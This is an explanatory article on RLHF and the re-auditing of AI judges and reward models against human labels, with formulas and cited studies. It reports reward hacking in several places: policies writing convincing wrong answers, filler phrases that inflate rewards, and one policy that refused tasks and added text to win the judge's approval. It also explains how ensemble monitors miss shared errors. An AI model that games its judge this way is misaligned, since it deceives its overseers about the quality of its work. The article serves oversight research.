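# When to re-check AI judges against human labels during preference-based training

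## Why does an AI judge need to be checked more than once?

Preference-based training is a late stage in building a language model, when developers adjust the model towards responses that people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A training run produces far more responses than people could read, so developers often have another model, the AI judge, grade them. Some judges are ordinary language models with a grading prompt. Others are reward models, which developers train on human comparisons to give responses a numerical score.

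Before relying on an AI judge, a careful team compares the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of responses. This measures the judge's accuracy on the kind of responses the model was writing at the time. Training then changes the model's responses, so the measured accuracy may no longer apply.

### The training loop

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into three steps: collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model, called the policy, against that reward model. In each round of optimisation, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, the judge scores them or picks the better of two, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the responses judged better more likely. The next round starts from the updated policy.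 When the judge is a prompted language model, the fitting step is skipped and the rest stays the same.

People supply the comparisons or the labels for the accuracy check only at the start. After that, the policy learns human preferences only through the judge, so it learns from the judge's errors as well as its correct verdicts.

Developers therefore limit how far the policy may move. They usually train it to maximise the judge's score minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out this method in statistical terms in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,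 estimates it by sampling responses from the current policy, taking the logarithm of each one's probability under that policy, subtracting the logarithm of its probability under the reference, and averaging the differences.

KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms is in nats. At 10 nats, the policy's typical response is about 22,000 times as probable as under the reference. Over a response of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is an increase of only about 5% per token. KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference, so a policy that has moved towards better answers can have the same KL divergence as one that has moved towards answers that fool the judge.

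### What a check measures

Suppose people label 200 of the policy's outputs, 100 as good and 100 as bad, and the judge grades the same 200. These outputs are the calibration set, and the results fit in a two-by-two table.

| | Good, according to people | Bad, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 90 | 30 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 70 |

The true-positive rate is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts, here 0.30. Discrimination is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.60. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad outputs equally often. For a judge that compares two responses, the columns become "people prefer A" and "people prefer B", and the arithmetic is the same.

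Statisticians call discrimination Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it over plain accuracy for choosing judges, because accuracy depends on the share of outputs that are good. If 95 outputs in 100 are good, a judge that accepts everything is 95% accurate but has zero discrimination.

The judge's raw pass rate equals the share of good outputs times the true-positive rate, plus the share of bad outputs times the false-positive rate. With the rates in the table and a policy that is right 20% of the time, the judge passes 42% of outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same two rates as an illustration in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show how to correct the bias. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the pass rate and dividing by the discrimination turns 42% back into 20%.

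The correction is only as accurate as the rates used in it. If training raises the judge's false-positive rate from 0.30 to 0.60 while true quality stays at 20%, the judge now passes 66% of outputs. Correcting that figure with the old rates gives an estimate of 60%, three times the true quality, even though the policy's answers haven't improved.

### Why the result belongs to one set of outputs

Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the proportion of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output is good. A change in the kind of bad output, from clumsy errors that the judge catches to fluent ones that it misses, makes the measurement inaccurate.

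Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a judge's rates carry over from one model to another, using exam questions with an answer key. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a discrimination of 0.53 on answers from one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.18 on answers from another, Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, its discrimination was about the same for both models, at 0.67 and 0.64. Whether rates transfer therefore varies, and finding out requires labels from both models. When Fiedler used one set of rates for both models in biology, the corrected comparison was wrong about which model was more accurate, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. Fiedler concludes that sharing a calibration "requires justification". A policy before and after training differs less than two models from different companies do, but reusing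 the judge's old rates after training still assumes that they carry over.

Training can also steer a policy's outputs towards the judge's errors, whereas ordinary drift changes outputs without regard to those errors. When users of a finished product start asking about new topics, for example, the outputs may or may not run into the judge's weak spots. A policy in training moves towards whatever scores well. Suppose all four of the policy's answers to a question are wrong and the judge accepts one. The update makes the accepted answer more probable, so the policy learns only how to write a wrong answer that passes. Casper and colleagues write that a reward model is inaccurate away from its training data, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go".

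An experiment by Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, isolates the effect of training against a judge. Zhou trained a small model on school mathematics, using its own accept-or-reject verdicts as the reward, and checked the results against an answer key that was not used in training. The judge's pass rate rose by 14 percentage points while accuracy stayed flat. In a control run with the same data and algorithm, Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key. The gap between pass rate and accuracy then changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points. The judge therefore became less reliable because the model was trained against it, not because of further training alone. Zhou had suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing, so the experiment gives little evidence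 of how large the effect would be in stronger models.

Some judges stay reliable throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that gives a probability that an answer is correct, and compares those probabilities with an answer key on all 25,600 samples that the policy wrote in each run. The probabilities stayed close to the true success rate as the policy changed, with an average error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's real accuracy. A team that assumes its judge will get worse, instead of measuring whether it does, will therefore sometimes pay for labels it did not need.

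Overoptimisation happens when training continues past the point where a higher judge score still means higher quality. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher judge scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer track what the developers wanted.

Meta ran into it with the social chatbots that Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe. The reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, where successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%. In a seven-day test with real users, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engaged, fell by 2.9%. (The yardstick there was user behaviour, which is what Meta was trying to raise, and not human ratings of quality.)

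### Three changes that look alike

A team that plots its judge's agreement with the latest human labels may see the line fall for quite different reasons.

One reason is policy shift, in which training changes the policy's outputs while the judge stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard example of a reward model that has learned to treat length as a sign of quality. The policy starts to write needlessly long answers, which score higher but are less useful to users.

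The judge itself can also change. Many judges are commercial models hosted by a vendor, who can replace them without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of outputs. The new judge graded more leniently, although nothing about the outputs had changed. Editing the grading prompt can have a similar effect.

Human standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and included only models whose versions had not changed. Votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% of the total, and for the same pair of models their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters also became harsher over time. Yet among the 2024 votes that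 picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. If paid annotators behave like these volunteers, labels of the form "acceptable or not" go out of date sooner than labels of the form "A is better than B". Annotators with written guidelines may well drift less, but the Arena data cannot show whether they do.

Human standards can also change because the policy's outputs have changed. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that developers revised their grading criteria as they read more outputs, and suggests that a change in outputs may call for fresh grading. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) tuned a judge to one wave of human ratings of research ideas and describes the result as "a fixed snapshot" of that wave's criteria.

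It helps to distinguish judge changes, changes in standards and policy shift because their remedies differ. After a judge change, a team can run the new judge on outputs that people have already labelled, with no new human labelling. After a change in standards, people need to relabel some old items. Only policy shift requires labels on on-policy outputs, meaning responses from the current policy. A frozen reference set, a fixed collection of items with fixed human labels, helps to tell these cases apart because the judge's scores on it can change only if the judge changes. For the same reason, it cannot detect policy shift. A judge can reproduce its old scores on the frozen set exactly while accepting most of the current policy's bad answers.

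### Measuring the judge and retraining it

Fresh human labels can serve two purposes, which the literature often conflates. In a re-audit, people label on-policy outputs and the team recomputes the table above to learn whether it should keep trusting the unchanged judge. In a judge refresh, the team uses new labels to retrain the judge or rewrite its prompt. This produces a different judge, whose error rates are unknown until someone measures them.

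Most of the evidence on frequency concerns refreshes, which update the judge with new training data. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest model's outputs before each round of tuning, reasoning that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on unfamiliar outputs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) calls repeated updates to the reward model a common remedy for overoptimisation. These schedules show what developers found workable, but not how long a measurement of the judge's accuracy stays valid, because new data can improve a judge even if it had not deteriorated.

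A judge still needs a re-audit after a refresh. Meta's chatbot team trained reward models in every development cycle, but version 12 went wrong anyway. Refreshes and re-audits can share a labelling budget if the team sets some labels aside. For Llama 2, Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models.

A team with a limited number of human labels has to decide when to use them. For refreshes, Casper and colleagues write that collecting new labels too often wastes some of the information in the old ones, while collecting them too rarely lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. They add that overoptimisation is hard to detect without labelled examples from the regions the policy is exploring, which is the argument for re-audits in particular.

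The team also has to decide which outputs people should label. A random sample of current outputs gives unbiased estimates of the judge's error rates, but it can be an inefficient way to find the judge's mistakes. If 90% of a policy's outputs are good, a random sample of 200 will include only about 20 bad ones. The false-positive rate, which is the error rate training is most likely to have raised, has to be estimated from those 20.

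## How fast does a judge's reliability fall during training?

A judge can lose most of its ability to tell good answers from bad in a single round of training, or almost none over a whole run. The loss depends largely on how often the policy is wrong and how readily the judge accepts wrong answers, and partly on chance. Most of the measurements come from tasks with an answer key or from simulations with a gold judge, a stronger model used in place of human labellers. Only Meta's chatbot work and one small before-and-after check rely on human judgments.

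### A single round of training

The judge's reliability fell most sharply in Zhou's experiment, which trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on its own verdicts. In each round, the model wrote and graded four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions. Zhou then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected for the same question, using at most 96 weight updates per round.

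Averaged over three runs on 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. (The 14-point rise mentioned earlier comes from the separate comparison with an answer-key reward.) In the one run for which Zhou breaks down the errors, the share of bad answers the judge accepted (its false-positive rate) rose from 0.651 to 0.906 in the first round. The share of good answers it accepted (its true-positive rate) stayed at about 0.96, so discrimination, the difference between the two rates, fell from 0.313 to 0.059.

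The policy and the judge were the same model, so training might have changed the judge too. To control for this, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade answers from before and after the round. Its false-positive rate on a sample of 128 questions still rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so changes in the answers caused at least part of the increase. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with arithmetic mistakes. Judges from other companies also accepted more of the wrong answers written after training.

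All this took 512 graded answers. When Zhou continued for five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy stayed flat. A team that waited until the fifth round to re-audit would have trained for four rounds on a reward that gave almost no information about correctness.

### What a stale correction reports

In the earlier example, correcting with old error rates gave three times the true accuracy. Rounded versions of Zhou's figures give a worse result. Suppose the calibration set gave a true-positive rate of 0.96 and a false-positive rate of 0.65, and therefore a discrimination of 0.31. Training then raises the false-positive rate to 0.91 and leaves true accuracy at 0.20. The judge's pass rate is now

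0.20 × 0.96 + 0.80 × 0.91 = 0.92.

The team corrects this figure with the rates it measured before training:

(0.92 − 0.65) / 0.31 = 0.87.

The corrected estimate of the policy's accuracy is 87%, but the true figure is 20%. The correction has removed only 5 of the 72 percentage points of error. Before training, the same formula correctly converted a pass rate of 71.2% to an accuracy of 20%. The team's records would therefore show accuracy rising from 20% to 87%, and the run would look very successful.

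Fresh labels reveal the problem, but they don't make the judge's scores useful again. The new rates give an estimated accuracy of (0.92 − 0.91) / 0.05 = 20%, but dividing by 0.05 multiplies small errors by 20. If the re-audit had put the false-positive rate at 0.90 instead of 0.91, the estimate would have been 33%. When discrimination is this low, the team would do better to estimate accuracy from the human labels alone.

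### Why accurate policies show a smaller gap

Zhou derives a simple formula for the gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's true accuracy. With A for accuracy, the pass rate breaks down as before:

pass rate = A × true-positive rate + (1 − A) × false-positive rate.

The true-positive rate is 1 minus the false-negative rate, which is the share of good answers that the judge rejects. Substituting that and subtracting A from both sides gives

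gap = (1 − A) × false-positive rate − A × false-negative rate.

The gap between a policy's pass rate and its accuracy, A, can't exceed 1 − A, because a false-positive rate can't exceed 1. If a policy is right 90% of the time, its pass rate can be at most 10 points above its accuracy, however bad the judge is. Zhou's settings follow this pattern.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
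|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning step by step | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

The negative gap on TruthfulQA means that the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

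A judge can be unreliable even when the gap between its pass rate and the true pass rate is small. In the step-by-step setting, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, and its pass rate looked roughly right only because there were few wrong answers to accept. Such a judge may be good enough for reporting average progress, but it isn't good enough for training on the questions the policy still gets wrong, where the false-positive rate applies to every answer.

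Part of the pattern also appears when the model can reason freely. On programming problems, a smaller Qwen3 model was right about 30% of the time by hidden tests, but the pass rate it gave itself was already 27.5 points higher before any training. Zhou then had the model write 16 programs per problem and kept the one its judge liked best. This raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Selection is a milder form of pressure than training because it doesn't change the policy.

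### The same recipe can give different results

Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment five times with Google's Gemma 3 12B, using a different random seed each time. The false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82 in three runs and did not rise in the other two. The starting model and procedure were the same each time, so a team that finds its judge still reliable after one training run has little evidence that it will stay reliable in the next.

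*Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of training runs with faulty graders, covers a similar study in which a policy trained on mathematics collapsed in 5 of 10 runs after it found a kind of output that the judge wrongly accepted.

Zhou suggests estimating the risk in advance by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate before training by the policy's error rate. This fits a run with Llama 3.1 8B, where the judge started with a false-positive rate of 0.13 on its own answers and the effect was weaker. But among the three Qwen3 judges that Zhou tracked, the 8B judge started with the lowest false-positive rate, 0.44, and ended with the highest, 0.93. The risk score may help a team decide which runs to check first, but a low score does not justify skipping a check.

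### Longer runs and stronger judges

Zhou's judges were small and the runs were short. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed policies for up to 1,200 steps on general instructions, which have no answer key. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained Qwen3 models of various sizes to reproduce its scores, then used those models as judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first.

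For every policy trained against an immediate-scoring judge, the training judge's scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum, while the gold judge's scores rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty on KL divergence prevented it.

Agreement with the gold judge before training was a poor predictor of which judges would stay reliable during training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14B immediate-scoring judge reached 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge 85.9. Yet gold scores eventually fell for policies trained against the 14B judge, while they kept rising for policies trained against the 4B judge.

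However, the reasoning judges' success was partly overstated by the gold scores. In those runs, gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. A full run took about 120 hours, so the sharp rise came roughly three to four days in. When Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one high-scoring policy, they found that it consistently refused the task and added text that led the judge to approve the refusal. The gold judge had failed along with the training judge, and they discovered this only by reading the outputs. Simulated results can therefore understate how far a judge has declined, because the gold judge may share its weaknesses.

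A stronger judge held up better in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained policies on medical and science questions using judges that grade against a list of criteria. The paper also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark not used in training. With the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. A team that tested the policy trained with the weaker judge only at the start and at step 450 would have seen a net improvement and missed the decline after step 200.

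*Checking the Checkers* also describes a run in which a trained judge's reward diverged from the true reward near step 450. Such step counts don't transfer from one team to another, because a step can cover very different amounts of training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, where the judge stayed reliable, the run lasted 100 steps of 256 responses each, or 25,600 responses in total. Liu and colleagues used at least 1,024 responses per step, so their policies reached that total within 25 steps, long before the late changes they describe.

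The policy in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* was also fairly accurate from the start, at 72% on a standard set of competition mathematics problems, which limits the possible gap. The judge was overconfident on problems that the policy mostly failed before training, giving answers an average 28% chance of being correct when 17% were. A longer run on hard problems would be a more demanding test. Employees of the company that built the judge wrote the paper.

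Zhou kept a judge reliable by having it solve each problem before comparing its answer with the policy's. With the result of this comparison as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched exactly, so it is hard to apply to essays or advice.

### Decline as a function of distance

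An older line of work looked for a general curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised GPT-3 models against those. Instead of counting steps, they measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

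R = d(α − β log d),

where R is the improvement over the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one, the curve was

R = d(α − βd).

In both cases the constant α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it shrinks. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence because d is the square root of the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly afterwards. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on values of n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results at n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

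The peak in the gold score is a late sign of trouble. The reward model's own score kept rising at a fairly steady rate with d, while each further unit of distance raised the gold score by less. The gap between the two scores had therefore been widening for some time before true quality began to fall.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could be optimised further against them before gold scores fell. More training data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size had little effect on when gold scores peaked, which happened at almost the same KL divergence for a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter one.

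These curves don't provide a general re-audit interval, because their constants belong to a particular reward model and fitting them takes gold scores from the run itself. KL divergence also isn't directly comparable across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

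The curve's shape has also held outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation to the policy's shift during training and argues that even unlimited labels on the starting policy's outputs wouldn't prevent it.

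Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate that splitting a run into k equal stages, and training a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. Each doubling of the number of stages would therefore add the same amount. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances can be summed across stages.

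### When a newer model writes the answers

Judges also become less reliable when no policy is trained against them, because newer models write differently. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on newer, stronger models' answers to the same questions. Each test item paired an answer that matched the answer key with one that didn't, and the judge had to pick the correct one in both orders of presentation.

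On olympiad-style mathematics, nine trained judges scored 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower when they moved to the stronger models' answers. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the losses were all below 2 points. These figures may overstate how much the judges had aged, because the same judge models without any special training lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the mathematics answers, and the average loss was about 3.5 points with or without training. Stronger models' mistakes seem harder for any judge to spot. Still, retraining on the stronger models' answers improved every judge's mathematics score on them, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so the old training data had become less suitable.

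Losses of a few points are small compared with Zhou's result, which suggests that optimising against the judge causes most of the decline in its reliability. The two studies use different tasks and measures, so the comparison is rough.

### What happened to Meta's reward models

The best evidence from human labels comes from Meta's social chatbots. Nie and colleagues trained a series of reward models, each on all the preference data collected up to a certain date, and tested every model on each batch of human comparisons. For the results in this table, annotators compared responses to existing conversations. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

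| Reward model's newest data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The September model agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its own batch but only 57.2% from the October batch, dated 25 days later. If its errors were spread evenly between the two options, its discrimination fell from 0.45 to 0.14. When annotators chatted with the characters live instead of reading old conversations, the model's agreement fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, almost exactly chance.

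The September model lost 15 points by October and then levelled off, doing about as well on the November and December batches. The October and November models also dropped sharply on the first batch they hadn't trained on. Part of each drop probably occurred because any model does better on data like its training data. That advantage would disappear on a new batch even if the policy hadn't changed.

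The table can't show how much of the rest came from policy shift. Over the same months, Meta drew new conversations from user traffic, and the pool of models that wrote the responses could change. The questions annotators answered also changed as the product gained features and new faults appeared. Nie and colleagues say they kept the annotation guidelines largely consistent, so a change in human standards is a less likely explanation, but this doesn't separate the other causes. To separate them, annotators would have to use the old instructions to compare responses the new policy wrote for old conversations.

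The failure of version 12 shows the harm such a decline can do. Version 11 had raised engagement depth by 18.2%. Version 12 lowered engagement depth despite a 70.7% win rate on user traffic, and engagement breadth, a measure of how many users engaged, barely changed (+0.05%). On conversations from internal testers, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. Meta released eight versions in about nine months, so the reward signal went from useful to misleading within roughly one release cycle. The team blamed optimisation into regions where the reward model was unreliable, and later treated very high win rates as a warning sign.

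Few studies directly check a judge against human labels both before and after training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) did, and found no decline. People labelled 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it, and most of the judges agreed with them more often on the later answers. The main judge, Qwen2.5 72B, reached 95% agreement after training, though with 100 labels the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The paper attributes the higher agreement to the trained models giving more definite answers, which are easier to grade. The task probably helped too. The grading prompt came from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions whose grader compares each answer with a known correct one, so the model being trained has little to gain by sounding convincing.

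## How can a team tell that the judge has become unreliable?

A team can test the judge directly by comparing its judgments with new human labels, but human labelling is slow, so teams also watch signals they can compute at every training step. These signals show that the outputs have changed, sometimes suspiciously, but not whether the judge is wrong about the new outputs.

### Signals that need no new labels

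KL divergence is the easiest signal to get because most training code already calculates it for the penalty. To use it as a warning, a team should measure it from the policy that generated the calibration set, which may be a later version than the penalty's reference policy. A large value means that many of the outputs the judge now grades are unlike those in the calibration set.

A policy can learn to exploit the judge while its KL divergence stays small. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that KL divergence treats all changes in probability alike, so a policy can adopt a flattering tone with little increase in KL divergence. Suppose one answer in ten used to end with a sentence that the judge overrates, and training makes every answer end that way without changing anything else. The KL divergence is then ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi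 (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained policies past 200 nats, so a warning limit suited to runs like theirs would miss this change.

A two-sample test compares old and new outputs directly. One common version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The team converts each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and chooses a function that scores the similarity of any two embeddings between 0 and 1. It then calculates

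MMD² = (average similarity of two old outputs) + (average similarity of two new outputs) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new output).

If training has changed nothing, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If they are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50, the result is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.30. To find out whether chance could explain a difference this large, the team shuffles the outputs between the two groups many times and recalculates the result each time. If the original result is above 95% of the shuffled ones, it is significant at the 5% level.

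Training is supposed to change the outputs, so this test will almost always find a difference if it compares enough outputs. The size of the difference is more informative than the test result, but even a large difference may reflect better answers.

Wolf and colleagues also used MMD to compare a reward model's scores with those from a gold judge. Every 300 training steps, both scored the policy's responses to 2,000 held-out instructions. The discrepancy fell at first, then rose again at high KL divergence, and it rose fastest in the first round of training. This comparison measures the reward model's error, but outside a simulation people would have to supply the gold scores. It also compares only the overall distribution of scores, and two judges could produce the same distribution while disagreeing about which responses deserve the high scores.

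*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) offers a more specific signal that needs no labels during the run. It trains a reward model to compress each response into a representation that keeps what predicts human preference and discards the rest. During policy training, the method measures how far each new response lies from the starting policy's responses in this representation. The signal is the share of new responses that are extreme outliers, so distant that fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses should lie as far out.

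In tests on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The outliers matched responses that GPT-4, used in place of human reviewers, had identified as exploiting the reward model. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation didn't reliably match such responses, so a team would have to build its judge this way from the start. A team with a prompted judge couldn't use the method at all.

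### Changes in style and very high win rates

Sudden changes in style are easier to interpret because a person can look at them. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta's chatbot team tracks features such as response length, the number of emojis and whether a response contains a phrase like "I feel like". The team compares how often each feature appears in the responses that annotators or the reward model chose and in those they rejected, and checks whether it becomes more common after each stage of training. If a feature is more common in the chosen responses and also becomes more common in the policy's outputs, the policy is probably exploiting the judge.

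*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on school mathematics. The policy's reward was the probability an evaluator model assigned to "yes" when prompted to judge whether the policy's solution was correct. Late in training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled up with stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

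Such phrases are obvious once someone has read the outputs, but a list of features written in advance would probably not include them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* compares tracking individual features to a game of whack-a-mole. It also describes evaluator stress tests, which examine the judge more directly. The team changes only the formatting of some policy responses and damages the content of others, then compares how much the judge's scores move. If formatting moves the scores more than content does, recent gains in the score are suspect. These tests can find only the weaknesses that the team thought to test.

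After version 12 failed, Nie and colleagues also set a limit on how often the reward model should prefer a new version to its predecessor. The win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally be about 60%, because a very large gain in one development cycle probably includes some of the reward model's errors. They calculate separate win rates for conversations from users and from internal testers, and treat a large gap between them as a second warning.

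Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. But the rule is based on one failure among eight released versions, and the right threshold probably depends on the reward model and the length of the cycle. The reward model can also overstate gains at win rates below 65%, which the rule allows. Before the public launch, human annotators preferred each new version to the previous one in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model's figures were 53.6% to 57.6%.

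Large gains can also be real. Early in the mathematics experiment, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% with the evaluator's answers as the only reward. In Zhou's experiment, the judge's pass rate jumped by 22 points in one round while accuracy stayed flat. A team that saw only the judge's scores would have had good reason to worry about both gains, but only the one in Zhou's experiment was false.

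A warning measure can also become less informative when a team uses it to control training. If the team penalises the policy for unusual responses, or keeps whichever version scores best on the measure, it favours policies that exploit the judge in ways the measure misses. It therefore helps to keep some checks out of the training process entirely.

### Why agreement among judges can mislead

Another common approach is to score each response with several judges and watch for disagreement. If the judges make different mistakes, they should disagree about a response that exploits one of them. But judges often make the same mistakes, which weakens this approach.

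Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences. In a simple case, each judge's score is the response's true quality plus a shared error, c, plus the judge's own independent error, u. With J judges,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The shared error appears only in the first formula. Suppose four judges start with Var(c) = 0.1 and Var(u) = 0.8. The average score's error has a variance of 0.3, and disagreement is 0.6. The model being trained then learns to exploit a weakness that all four judges share, so Var(c) rises to 1.0 while Var(u) falls to 0.4. The variance of the error is now 1.1, more than three times as large, but disagreement has halved to 0.3. A team that watched only disagreement would conclude that its judges had become more reliable.

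More judges or better statistics alone can't reveal errors that all the judges share. If every judge scores a response at 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every judge overrating it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding shared errors requires either outside information about quality or extra assumptions. Adding one stronger judge as a check doesn't fully solve the problem, because that judge's own mistakes look exactly like errors shared by the rest of the panel.

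Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups of reward models reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it, because all the models in a group shared some errors. In the mathematics experiment with stock phrases, a panel of four models from different developers didn't prevent the collapse. The average reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and most of the panel approved the same empty phrases. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse.

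Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly judges' errors are correlated and took a majority vote over several verdicts from the same model on each item. For the Qwen3 judges, the correlation between errors was at least 0.94 on a difficult set of comparisons, and for MiniMax's models it was about 0.66 to 0.71. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

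Correlation between judges reduces their effective number to roughly J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of judges and ρ is their correlation (Afrin and Shihab). Five judges with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent ones.

Warning signs can also conflict. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained with weaker or stronger penalties for moving away from a reference model. Stronger penalties kept the policy's responses closer to the reward model's training data, which should make the scores more trustworthy, but they also increased disagreement among a group of reward models about those responses. Both trends held at every penalty level tested, so ranking the policies by distance from the training data would have given the opposite order to ranking them by disagreement.

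### Why repeating an ordinary test causes false alarms

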